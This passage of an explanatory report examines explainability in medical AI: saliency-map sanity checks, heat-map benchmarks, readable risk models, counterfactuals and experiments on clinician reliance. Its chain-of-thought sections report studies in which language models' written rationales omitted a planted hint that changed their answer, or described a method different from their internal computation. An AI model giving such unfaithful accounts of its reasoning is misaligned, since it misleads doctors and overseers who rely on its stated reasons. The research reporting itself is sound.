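In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training, so that a picture of a shoe might carry the label "coat". The networks memorised over 95% of these false labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

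This may be because some methods mainly trace outlines. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network, and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. A radiologist who sees a tumour's border highlighted may therefore be seeing little more than an edge in the image.

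*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result depends on the task, because almost any map will outline the object in a picture that contains only one. In its experiments, each picture contained several objects, and one network was trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and passed the modified checks. This supports the method in some settings, but a hospital would still need to test it on X-rays, because a method that passes on digits may not pass on a different task.

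### Comparing heat maps with radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on chest X-rays with ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference. Other radiologists then outlined the same findings to show how closely experts match each other. The researchers measured overlap (the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover) and hit rate (how often the hottest point on the map lay inside the reference outline).

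Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods overall, but its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% worse. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where overlap was 76.2% worse. Performance was worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. However, Grad-CAM matched the reference better than the radiologists did for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

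Accurate classification did not guarantee that the heat map marked the right place. The network recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point on the map was on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have relied on something near the device, or it may have relied on the device and the map was wrong. Saporta and colleagues point out that overlap between the map and the device cannot settle this, because a faithful map of a badly trained network and an unfaithful map of a good one look equally poor. They concluded that heat maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

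### Recent tests in pathology

Newer studies try to separate these questions by testing the map against the network. In a deletion test, a program removes parts of the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records how fast the predicted probability falls. The probability should fall quickly if the map is faithful. An insertion test adds the parts back in the same order.

Rahnfeld, Naouar and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification*, used both tests on a network for detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes, with data from 399 slides. A lower deletion score is better, and removing parts in random order gave 0.77. Integrated Gradients scored 0.65, not much better than random, although its maps picked out individual tumour cells and looked sensible. ViT-Shapley, a fast way of approximating Shapley values, scored 0.19. The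 one pathologist who judged the maps also liked its maps best.

Rahnfeld and colleagues discuss weaknesses in the deletion test itself. If a slide shows five tumour cells and the network relies on one, removing that cell may barely change the output, because the remaining cells are enough to support the same result. A map that faithfully highlights the cell the network used would then score poorly. The test also favours methods that work by removing parts of the image, such as ViT-Shapley.

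ViT-Shapley is fast because it produces the maps with a neural network, which takes about three days to train. Classifiers often behave oddly when parts of an image are missing, so the researchers also trained a substitute for the classifier that could handle incomplete images. A pathologist reading the map would therefore be relying on a neural network that is itself a black box to explain the classifier.

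Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, tested several methods on three networks for agreement with pathologists and faithfulness to the network. The test used 2,847 small images on which experts had marked the tumour. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, agreed best with the experts, with an overlap of 0.52. (Two areas of equal size have that overlap if they share about 68% of their pixels.) SHAP reached 0.46 and ordinary Grad-CAM 0.38. SHAP was the most faithful to the network, however. Masking the pixels SHAP ranked highest lowered the predicted probability of cancer by an average of 0.61 over the whole test.

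The map that looked most like a pathologist's reading was not the one that best reflected how the network reached its answer. Costa da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for busy clinics and SHAP for research. That seems the wrong way round for a clinician who wants to know why the network gave its answer, because a map that resembles a correct reading is the most persuasive, even if it reflects the network less well. SHAP also has a drawback, since its maps varied between similar images, which he attributes to the reference images.

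He also reports that more accurate networks produced maps closer to the experts' markings, with a correlation of 0.81. That correlation is based on three networks whose AUCs all lay between 0.968 and 0.987, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

Many developers still judge heat maps by a quick look. *ViTCNN*, a paper from March 2026, describes a network for cervical images and mammograms. An expert reviewed some of the network's Grad-CAM and LIME maps and found that they matched known signs of disease. The paper presents this as proof that the network bases its decisions on clinically meaningful regions, but an edge detector's output might well have passed the same inspection. *Explainable ensemble deep learning with semantic searching for skin disease classification*, from October 2026, acknowledges that its images came without outlines of the lesions, so its developers could judge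 their heat maps only by eye.

### Finding faults over many cases

Heat maps and feature scores are much better at helping developers and auditors find faults. They helped expose the letters in the corners of the COVID-19 X-rays. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by nearly fifty researchers, rejects post hoc explanations as a basis for users' trust but accepts that they are useful for debugging.

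An auditor can find a flaw in a model even when many of its explanations are wrong. Suppose a network relies on the corner letter in 400 of 1,000 X-rays, and its heat maps are wrong three times in ten, at random. The letter still lights up in about 280 images, which is enough to notice. For record-based classifiers, an auditor can average the size of each feature's SHAP score over thousands of patients. If "referred from the cancer clinic" ranks near the top, the developers know what to investigate.

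The auditor can then test the suspicion without relying on the explanation, by swapping the letters on 500 X-rays and running the network again. If the predictions change, the network uses the letter. The test takes an afternoon, so little time is lost if the explanation turns out to be wrong. The developers can also crop the corners, retrain the network and measure its accuracy at another hospital.

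Averaging heat maps doesn't remove errors that they all share, and a method that doesn't depend on the network's weights will miss a shortcut in all 1,000 images. Hatherley and colleagues cite other work by Adebayo in which explanations failed to reveal that a model was relying on spurious correlations. An audit that uses only heat maps and finds no shortcuts is therefore weak evidence that the network has none.

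The doctor has one map for one patient and usually can't alter the image and run the network again. That map is evidence for the result only if maps tend to look different when the network is right than when it is wrong. If maps look sensible for 90% of correct results and 70% of wrong ones, a sensible-looking map has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.70, or about 1.3. Seeing such a map should raise the doctor's confidence in a positive result from 80% to 84%, if 80% of the network's positive results are right. Nobody can calculate the real ratio from Costa da Silva's overlap figures, because he left out the images the networks misclassified.

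## Using readable models and explanations in words

Feature scores and heat maps describe a black box from the outside. A supplier can instead build a readable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, or use a language model, which gives reasons in ordinary sentences. A doctor may well find either easier to use than a heat map, but only a readable model's reasons are sure to be the ones that produced the result.

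### Working out a result by hand

Gynaecologists have had a readable model for ovarian cancer since 1990. The Risk of Malignancy Index is a short points score:

index = *U* × *M* × CA-125

*M* is 1 before the menopause and 3 after it. *U* is based on an ultrasound scan, with one point for each of five features, such as solid areas or a cyst with several compartments. *U* is 0 for no points, 1 for one point, and 3 for two or more. British guidelines recommend referring women with an index of 250 or more to a specialist team.

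Suppose the 61-year-old woman's scan shows a cyst with several compartments but none of the other features. Then *U* is 1, *M* is 3 and her CA-125 is 90, so the index is 1 × 3 × 90 = 270 and her doctor refers her. The doctor can also see where the formula will fail. If a scan shows none of the five features, *U* is 0, so the index is 0 even when CA-125 is 5,000, and a doctor who knows the formula would not be reassured by that result.

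A short decision tree is just as easy to follow. It consists of a few questions in sequence, such as whether the woman is past the menopause and whether her CA-125 is over 35, and her path through them is the case explanation.

Additive models are more flexible. They keep the weighted sum from the first section, and the way of turning it into a probability, but replace each weight with a curve:

*s* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

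The curve for CA-125 might stay flat up to 35, rise steeply to 200 and then level off. The developers can print every curve, and the doctor reads her patient's contribution off each one. With invented numbers, the woman's result might look like this:

| Line | Contribution to *s* |
|---|---|
| Starting level | −4.0 |
| CA-125 of 90 | +1.5 |
| Age 61 | +0.7 |
| Two months of bloating | +0.4 |
| Total | −1.4, a probability of 20% |

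These lines are the calculation itself, so they also resolve the earlier question about counting a symptom twice. The result already includes the bloating, and without it the total would be −1.8, which corresponds to 14%.

### The rule that asthma lowers the risk

In the 1990s the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked with a team that was training models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home to save money. A neural network was the most accurate. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's summary of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes another model trained on the same data that was less accurate but consisted of plain rules. One of those rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

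The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regard asthma as a serious risk in pneumonia, so hospitals admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than the general population's.

The rule therefore predicted well for patients who receive the usual care. But the team wanted to use the model to decide who should receive that care. If doctors relied on it to send people with asthma home as "low risk", those patients would lose the treatment that had made their risk low. As with the priest's visits in the intensive-care model, testing in other hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those hospitals also admit people with asthma promptly. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and possibly others that nobody could see.

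Caruana later trained an additive model to predict deaths from pneumonia, and the asthma rule reappeared in one of its curves. Caruana (2022) reports that chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway also seemed to lower the risk, presumably for the same reason. He warns about curves that jump at round numbers, because the cause is almost always human behaviour or policy. For example, if the risk of death drops just as a blood value passes 50, that may be where doctors start treatment.

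In his view, the model is good enough for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, and for that question the asthma rule is correct. Developers can easily repair the model by redrawing the asthma curve without touching the others. Deleting asthma from the data would work less well, since inputs such as inhaler prescriptions could stand in for it. Deciding where to put the new curve is harder, because hardly any of the asthma patients in the data went without treatment, so doctors have to use other evidence.

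A reader will also question a rule only if it surprises her. If the model had overrated the danger of fever because of a quirk in the records, its rule about fever would have looked sensible.

### Rudin's argument for replacing black boxes

Besides recommending readable models, Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to a black box would equal the black box, so the hospital would need only the explanation (quoted in Hatherley and colleagues). Any simpler explanation must then be wrong somewhere.

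An explanation of one result can be both short and correct, even when an explanation of the whole model cannot. A decision tree with a million questions may need only about twenty of them for a particular patient's result, and listing those twenty would be entirely faithful. Hatherley and colleagues also defend approximate explanations. They point out that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that people rely on human experts whose explanations often do not match how they reached their judgments.

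Their reply gives a doctor reason to accept a rough explanation when she can't get a better one. But if a readable model is equally accurate, she can have an exact explanation. Whether she should settle for a rough one therefore depends largely on Rudin's other claim, that readable models lose little accuracy.

### How much accuracy a readable model loses

Rudin makes this claim about structured data, meaning named measurements such as age or haemoglobin, and Abgrall and colleagues repeat it for medicine, citing her work. The best independent support is a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues of 71 studies that compared logistic regression (the weighted sum from the first section) with machine-learning methods for predicting medical outcomes. The methods had the same AUC on average in the comparisons at low risk of bias. Machine learning had a higher average AUC only in the comparisons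 at high risk of bias.

Additive models are more flexible than logistic regression. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, Caruana writes that his are often as accurate as full-complexity models. On the pneumonia data, his model had an AUC of about 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. Caruana developed the method, so he is not a neutral judge, but his result agrees with the review.

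Readable models are harder to build for images, because no short list of pixels could identify a tumour. In 2024 Donnelly and colleagues, a team that included Rudin, simplified Mirai, a neural network that predicts breast cancer from mammograms. Their version bases its score on differences between the left and right breast. It predicted cancer within a year less well than Mirai did, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.84. It also kept Mirai's early layers, so a radiologist can follow only the final comparison.

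### Rules that vote on an infection

Peritoneal dialysis cleans the blood by running fluid into the abdomen, and bacteria sometimes get in. A laboratory culture can take days to identify them, but the doctor has to choose an antibiotic straight away. Tarasyuk, Gorbenko and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of the infecting organism in peritoneal dialysis patients with acute peritonitis*, built a readable classifier to help with that choice. They used 49 immune markers in the abdominal fluid of 82 patients at a hospital in Cardiff.

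The classifier is a Tsetlin machine, which learns logical rules. It divides each marker's range into bands, typically four, and combines them into conditions such as "marker A in the top band and marker B not in the lowest". A rule counts as one vote if the patient meets all its conditions. Patient 005-2 matched three of the ten rules for Gram-negative bacteria and none of the ten for Gram-positive bacteria, so the result was Gram-negative. The two groups often need different antibiotics. A doctor can see which rules matched, which markers kept the others from matching, and how often each rule was wrong in past patients. If one marker decided the result, the doctor can ask the laboratory to measure it again.

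The classifier makes four decisions in turn, starting with whether any bacteria will grow and ending with which kind of Gram-positive bacterium is responsible. In patients whose data weren't used for training, it was right 92% to 100% of the time at each step, while a neural network was right 68% to 82% of the time.

This result is only weak evidence for readable models, because the network was a poor comparison. It had 13,000 artificial neurons but at most 66 patients to learn from, and it largely memorised their data. It distinguished Gram-positive from Gram-negative bacteria correctly 70% of the time. Always answering "Gram-positive" would have been right 73% of the time, since 46 of the 63 patients with identified bacteria had Gram-positive ones.

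The classifier's reported accuracy may also be too high, because Tarasyuk and colleagues tuned it separately for each step on the same small group of patients. The 100% comes from a step with only 31 patients. Errors accumulate across steps, so a patient whose infection needs all four decisions has about an 80% chance of a correct final answer, if the errors at each step are independent. A single classifier that separated all five groups at once reached 60% accuracy. The researchers take some reassurance from an 85% overlap between their most useful markers and those in their earlier analysis, but that analysis used the same patients. They say the method needs testing in independent groups, and clear rules don't remove that need.

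### A race term that everyone could read

Laboratories use a published formula to estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. From 1999 to 2021, the standard American versions included the patient's race. The 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, better kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine.

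Suppose a man's result is 18 without this factor. If the laboratory records him as Black, his result becomes 18 × 1.159 = 20.9. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their result is 20 or less, so the factor would have delayed his start. Abgrall and colleagues link the use of race in these formulas to wider disparities in the diagnosis of kidney disease.

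The race factor in the equation for estimating kidney function was visible for two decades, and most laboratories kept using it. Because the equation was readable, though, critics could point to one number, calculate whom it affected and ask for its removal. A version published in 2021 leaves race out. It slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients and overestimates it in others, but measuring a second substance, cystatin C, reduces both errors. A neural network trained on hospital records might pick up race from postcodes or patterns of care, and it would contain no single factor for critics to remove.

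### How a language model produces a reason

A language model generates text one word, or part of a word, at a time. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next word, selects a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Models often answer hard questions better if they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. These steps become part of the text the model uses to calculate its answer, so they can influence the answer. But the text still includes the question, and the model may get the answer directly from the question through calculations that never appear as words.

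Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe how researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the process resembled a lookup table, with a component for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The model learned from texts in which people explain addition this way, so it would be likely to give that explanation however it had done the calculation.

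A rationale written after the answer has even less connection with it, because the model only has to produce text that fits the answer already given. What the user sees may be even further removed. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, note that some products hide the chain of thought and show a summary by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing".

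### Planting a hint

Researchers can't directly see which information produced a model's answer, so they change the information and observe the effect. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They then repeated the questions with an added line that named a wrong option as the correct answer. If a model switched to that option, the hint had almost certainly caused the switch, and a faithful rationale should have mentioned the hint.

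| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Rationale mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

Following a hint is sometimes reasonable, since a person might also defer to someone who claims to know the answer, but the rationale conceals that the model did so. Suppose the woman's doctor writes "probably ovarian cancer" in the referral letter, and the hospital's language model adopts that diagnosis but lists the woman's age, bloating and CA-125 as its reasons. The doctor will take this for a second opinion, although it is largely the doctor's own.

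Tests outside medicine gave similar results. Barez and colleagues cite one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In 2023, other researchers found that the accuracy of older models fell by as much as 36% when the correct answer was always in the same position in the prompt's examples. The rationales never mentioned this pattern. Afolabi and colleagues tried something similar, but found almost no effect on the newer models.

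Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale can leave out a hint and still be faithful in other respects, since any short text omits most of a large calculation. When they gave models more room to write, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written steps even if those steps never mention it. Afolabi and colleagues limited rationales to five steps, so longer ones might have mentioned the hint more often. But it matters little to a doctor that a rationale is faithful in other respects if it omits the fact that decided the answer.

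### Changing the patient

Other experiments alter the medical facts. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed details in exam questions, for instance by turning "mild" into "severe" or swapping the patient's sex. When they replaced "acute" with "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the small model Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute illness and gave the same drug.

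In the 11 models whose rationales Xu and colleagues could read, 72.9% of such changes to the questions affected neither the rationale nor the answer. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 of the altered questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A rationale can also reasonably leave out a detail that makes no difference. But damaging the written steps left accuracy unchanged, and the models did no worse when they answered without any steps. On these questions, at least, the steps contributed little to the answer. However, most of the models were small, and exam questions may need less reasoning than a complicated patient.

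In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to name the clinical facts behind their answers, then removed those facts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The proportion was lower for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%). They take this difference as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and add the reasons afterwards.

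A more innocent explanation is that questions with plenty of evidence are easier to answer correctly, and their answers don't change when one fact is removed. If a patient has crushing chest pain, a typical electrocardiogram and a raised troponin, a cardiologist will still diagnose a heart attack if any one of these facts is missing, although all three are reasons for the diagnosis. Rahnfeld and colleagues found the same weakness in the deletion test for heat maps. It also applies to the test by Afolabi's team, who removed the passages their models had quoted and saw the answer change about 10% of the time.

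Bolla also found that when a model answered the same question ten times, the lists of facts it gave had only 3% to 13% of their entries in common on average, although its answer was usually the same. Differences in wording may account for part of this, but a doctor who asks the same question twice should expect to read different reasons.

### Checking what a rationale cites

Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 relied on the written steps to show how the model reasoned. The experiments above give little support for doing so. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and users should stop asking models for reasons altogether.

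A written rationale may contain useful evidence even if the model didn't rely on it, so rejecting it for that reason alone seems too strict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects the model's calculation, whether it makes sense to people, and whether it helps them do what they want to do. An explanation that doesn't reflect the calculation can still help people do what they want to do.

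Software might offer a case explanation such as "I considered the trend in CA-125 and judged it worrying", but the doctor cannot check what it considered. A statement such as "CA-125 was 41 on 3 March and 90 on 2 June" gives her grounds for action. She can check both results in the laboratory record, and a doubling in three months is a reason to investigate, regardless of how the software produced the statement. A guideline can also provide grounds for action, provided that the software gives the passage and she reads it.

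A model can cite accurate evidence and still mislead by leaving other evidence out. For example, a model that predicts cancer may cite the patient's rising CA-125 but omit an old letter that mentions endometriosis, which can also raise CA-125. The doctor can guard against this by also asking for evidence against the diagnosis, and by reading the record herself when the decision is important.

### "Had the marker been 20"

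A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "had CA-125 been 20, the result would have been low risk". The program finds one by altering the inputs and rerunning the classifier, usually searching for the smallest change that alters the output. The explanation is therefore true of the classifier, whereas a doctor cannot assume that a language model's rationale is true of the model.

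A counterfactual explanation is most useful for showing how close a result is to the cut-off. With the Risk of Malignancy Index, the doctor can work this out herself. The woman's index is three times her CA-125, so it reaches the cut-off of 250 at a CA-125 of about 83. Her CA-125 of 90 is only just above that, and a second blood sample might well fall below it. An explanation that began "Had the marker been 20" would be equally true but would hide how close she is to the cut-off.

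One result can have many counterfactuals. The woman's index would also have been low if she had not reached the menopause (1 × 1 × 90 = 90) or if her scan had shown none of the five features. For a program to choose the smallest change, a developer has to decide how to compare seven units of CA-125 with a cyst or several years of age. The program may also suggest impossible patients, such as a woman of 30 who is past the menopause with no illness to account for it, unless someone has specified which combinations to exclude. As with the feature scores, a lower CA-125 level would change the classifier's output but not necessarily the woman's risk.

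For images, developers train a second network to redraw the X-ray so that it would get the opposite result. Abgrall and colleagues mention that DeGrave's team used this method, along with heat maps, to study the COVID-19 classifiers. The redrawn image can show that the letter in the corner matters, but the network may change several things at once, and nobody can follow how it chose them.

### Similar past patients

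Software can also show the doctor earlier cases that resemble the current patient's. It might report that 7 of the 50 most similar women in the hospital's records had ovarian cancer. Doctors already reason from patients they remember, and here they can open the records and judge whether those women resemble the patient.

How faithfully similar past cases explain a result depends on the classifier. Some classifiers find the nearest past cases and count their outcomes, so the cases shown are the actual basis of the result. If a neural network made the prediction and a second program then looked up similar patients, the network may have used a feature of the current patient that those patients do not share.

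The software also needs a definition of similarity. If it compares age, symptoms and CA-125, the doctor can ask whether those are the right features and how much each counts. If it compares X-rays by the numbers inside a neural network, two images may count as similar because they came from the same machine. Small groups also give imprecise estimates. If 7 of 50 similar women had cancer, the observed rate is 14%, but the true rate among such women could plausibly be from 7% to 26%. A doctor who sees only three cases on the screen could easily give one memorable cancer more weight than better evidence.

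Past patients' outcomes also depended on their treatment. A doctor deciding whether to send home a man with pneumonia and asthma might see that nearly all of 20 similar men survived, but she would have to open their records to learn that they had been in intensive care.

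## How opacity and explanations change what clinicians decide

An explanation is useful to a clinician only if it improves her decisions. Researchers test this by giving clinicians automated results, some right and some wrong, and varying the information that accompanies them. These experiments measure trust, reliance, and appropriate reliance, which are easy to confuse. Afroogh and colleagues define trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

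Suppose a classifier answers yes or no for 100 patients and is correct for 80 of them. A doctor who follows every answer is correct for the same 80. A second doctor overrides 20 answers, of which 15 were wrong and 5 were right, so she is correct for 90 patients. A third doctor overrides 20 answers at random. On average, only 4 of those were wrong, so she is correct for 68 patients. The second and third doctors rely on the classifier equally often, and they might report equal trust in it. An explanation would help the third doctor only if it showed her which answers to override.

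Clinicians over-rely on a system when they follow its wrong answers and under-rely on it when they override its right ones. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing other information.

### Wrong readings without a reason

In a 2003 experiment by Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 30 trainee doctors read ten electrocardiograms with and without the computer's printed diagnosis. When the computer was right, its reading raised the share of findings they interpreted correctly from 53% to 68%. When it was wrong, the share fell from 57% to 48%, though that fall could have been due to chance.

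The clearer result was that doctors who saw a wrong computer reading agreed with it 68% of the time, while doctors who had not seen it made the same mistake 35% of the time. So about half of the agreement was automation bias, and the rest would have happened anyway. The doctors had the tracing throughout and could have checked every reading against it.

Software can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag an abnormality. Early mammography software placed marks, called prompts, on suspicious spots. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) had 20 readers examine 60 sets of mammograms with prompts. Thirty sets showed cancer, and the researchers chose these so that the software's output was wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers examined the same mammograms without prompts and found more of the cancers. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to prompt correctly, which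 suggests that readers took a missing prompt as reassurance. Some of the gap may reflect differences in skill, because the two groups were different people.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each shown with a rating that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

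| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists did not rate the same mammograms unaided, so we cannot tell how many they would have misjudged anyway. Still, the groups performed very differently when the suggestions were wrong, even though they had performed almost identically with correct ones, so a hospital that checked its staff's performance only with correct suggestions would miss the difference.

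### What pathologists and other clinicians ask for

When asked, many clinicians are less troubled by black boxes than the public debate suggests. Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating artificial intelligence in pathology*, interviewed 15 pathologists, seven laboratory technicians and two computer scientists at two Dutch hospitals. Several thought reproducible results mattered much more than understanding the software. One pathologist had no idea how a telephone works but trusted it because it worked reliably. Another compared AI with the analysers in clinical chemistry, where the chemist remains responsible for calibration and can reject a result he doubts.

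The telephone comparison only partly holds, because a caller knows at once when a call fails, while a pathologist may not learn for months, if ever, that a diagnosis was wrong. Lack and colleagues argue that people adjust their trust in machines mainly through experience, as when a washing machine's time estimates are repeatedly too short. That kind of learning needs feedback, and reproducible results cannot replace that feedback, as Rufer's forty false positives showed.

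Some of the people Drogt's team interviewed wanted explanations for at least some of the software's results. One computer scientist saw little need for them when software counts dividing cells, but thought a user would want to know how it had reached a diagnosis of cancer. One pathologist hoped to ask the software why it had not chosen another diagnosis, and expected to learn more from the answer than from colleagues who say they "just see this". The interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, when most participants had to imagine working with AI every day.

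Clinicians who already use such software give similar answers. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) combined 44 interview and focus-group studies with about 1,100 participants. In one of these studies, 20 doctors and nurses at an American hospital with a machine-learning sepsis alert were generally willing to trust it without fully understanding it. They saw its role as supporting, and worried that relying on it too much would erode their skills.

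Clinicians often ask for guidance on what to do next. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, whereas the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their usual work. In this report's terms, they wanted grounds for action. Patients may want a different kind of explanation. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

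### Liking an explanation and deciding better

People's ratings of an explanation can depend on its format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested explanations for QCancer, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of having cancer. Medical students and members of the public reported more trust in a simple method, which removes one input at a time, than in SHAP. But the simple method had no clear advantage when both appeared as charts. It did better only when it appeared as text and SHAP as charts, so participants may have been rating the text more than the method.

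Clinicians' ratings of advice do not reliably predict how they act on it. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays with written advice. People had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled it as coming from either an AI system or a radiologist. Radiologists rated the "AI" advice as lower in quality, yet wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong.

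*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* compared doctors' ratings of AI explanations with their behaviour in a more realistic setting. Nineteen intensive-care doctors examined mannequins and patient data in a simulation suite, with an experimenter acting as the nurse, and prescribed fluids and drugs for six patients with sepsis. They then saw an AI recommendation with explanations and could revise their prescription. The doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look any more at the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't correlate with how long they had looked at them.

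An explanation can also increase trust without improving accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested a classifier trained on 3,611 skin images in which dermatologists had marked the signs of melanoma. The classifier diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two of these signs, then named them and outlined them on the image. The 116 clinicians who tested it trusted it more and were more confident in their own diagnoses with these explanations than with the classifier's diagnosis alone. They were not significantly more accurate, so they may also have been more confident in their mistakes.

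### Heat maps from a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model, a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Half saw only the AI's predictions, and the other half also saw heat maps as explanations.

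Each participant saw three patients with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with pneumonia, so an attentive reader had a chance to notice the fault.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
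|---|---|---|
| From the standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| From the biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are relative to an accuracy of 73% without AI. With the biased model, the heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have prevented more than half of the harm or added slightly to it. About two thirds of the participants had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, and the heat maps, which came without training, did little to alert them.

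The biased predictions did about four times as much harm as the standard ones did good. A hospital would gain more by testing a model on its own patients before using it, and rejecting it if it is biased, than by adding heat maps to a biased model.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

In other experiments, explanations have helped clinicians. Senoner and colleagues (2024) had 113 radiologists look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays each, using the same neural network with or without heat maps. Those with heat maps had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) 4.7 percentage points higher than those without. A lung lesion has a definite location on the image, so a radiologist can check whether the coloured area contains one.

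Annotations on an image seem to help most when the reader has less training in the task. In a second X-ray experiment by Gaube's group, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, participants again reviewed eight cases. Some saw only the advice, while others also saw an annotation marking the problem. Accuracy was highest with annotated advice labelled as coming from AI. Doctors from internal and emergency medicine may benefit especially, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. All the advice was correct, so the experiment shows that annotations can reduce under-reliance but not whether they increase over-reliance.

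Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) included some wrong AI advice in their later study of brain scans, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. They asked 125 participants from ten countries to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction and annotations. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports from the version published in the *Lancet Digital Health* that 50 participants were radiologists and that the advice was right for 80% of scans.

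Under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance, and annotations reduced under-reliance, mostly on difficult scans with bleeding. Yesil gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for correct, annotated advice compared with no AI. For a reader who is right 80% of the time alone, that would raise the odds of being right from 4 to 7.4, or accuracy to 88%. The annotations account for only part of this gain, which includes the benefit of the prediction itself.

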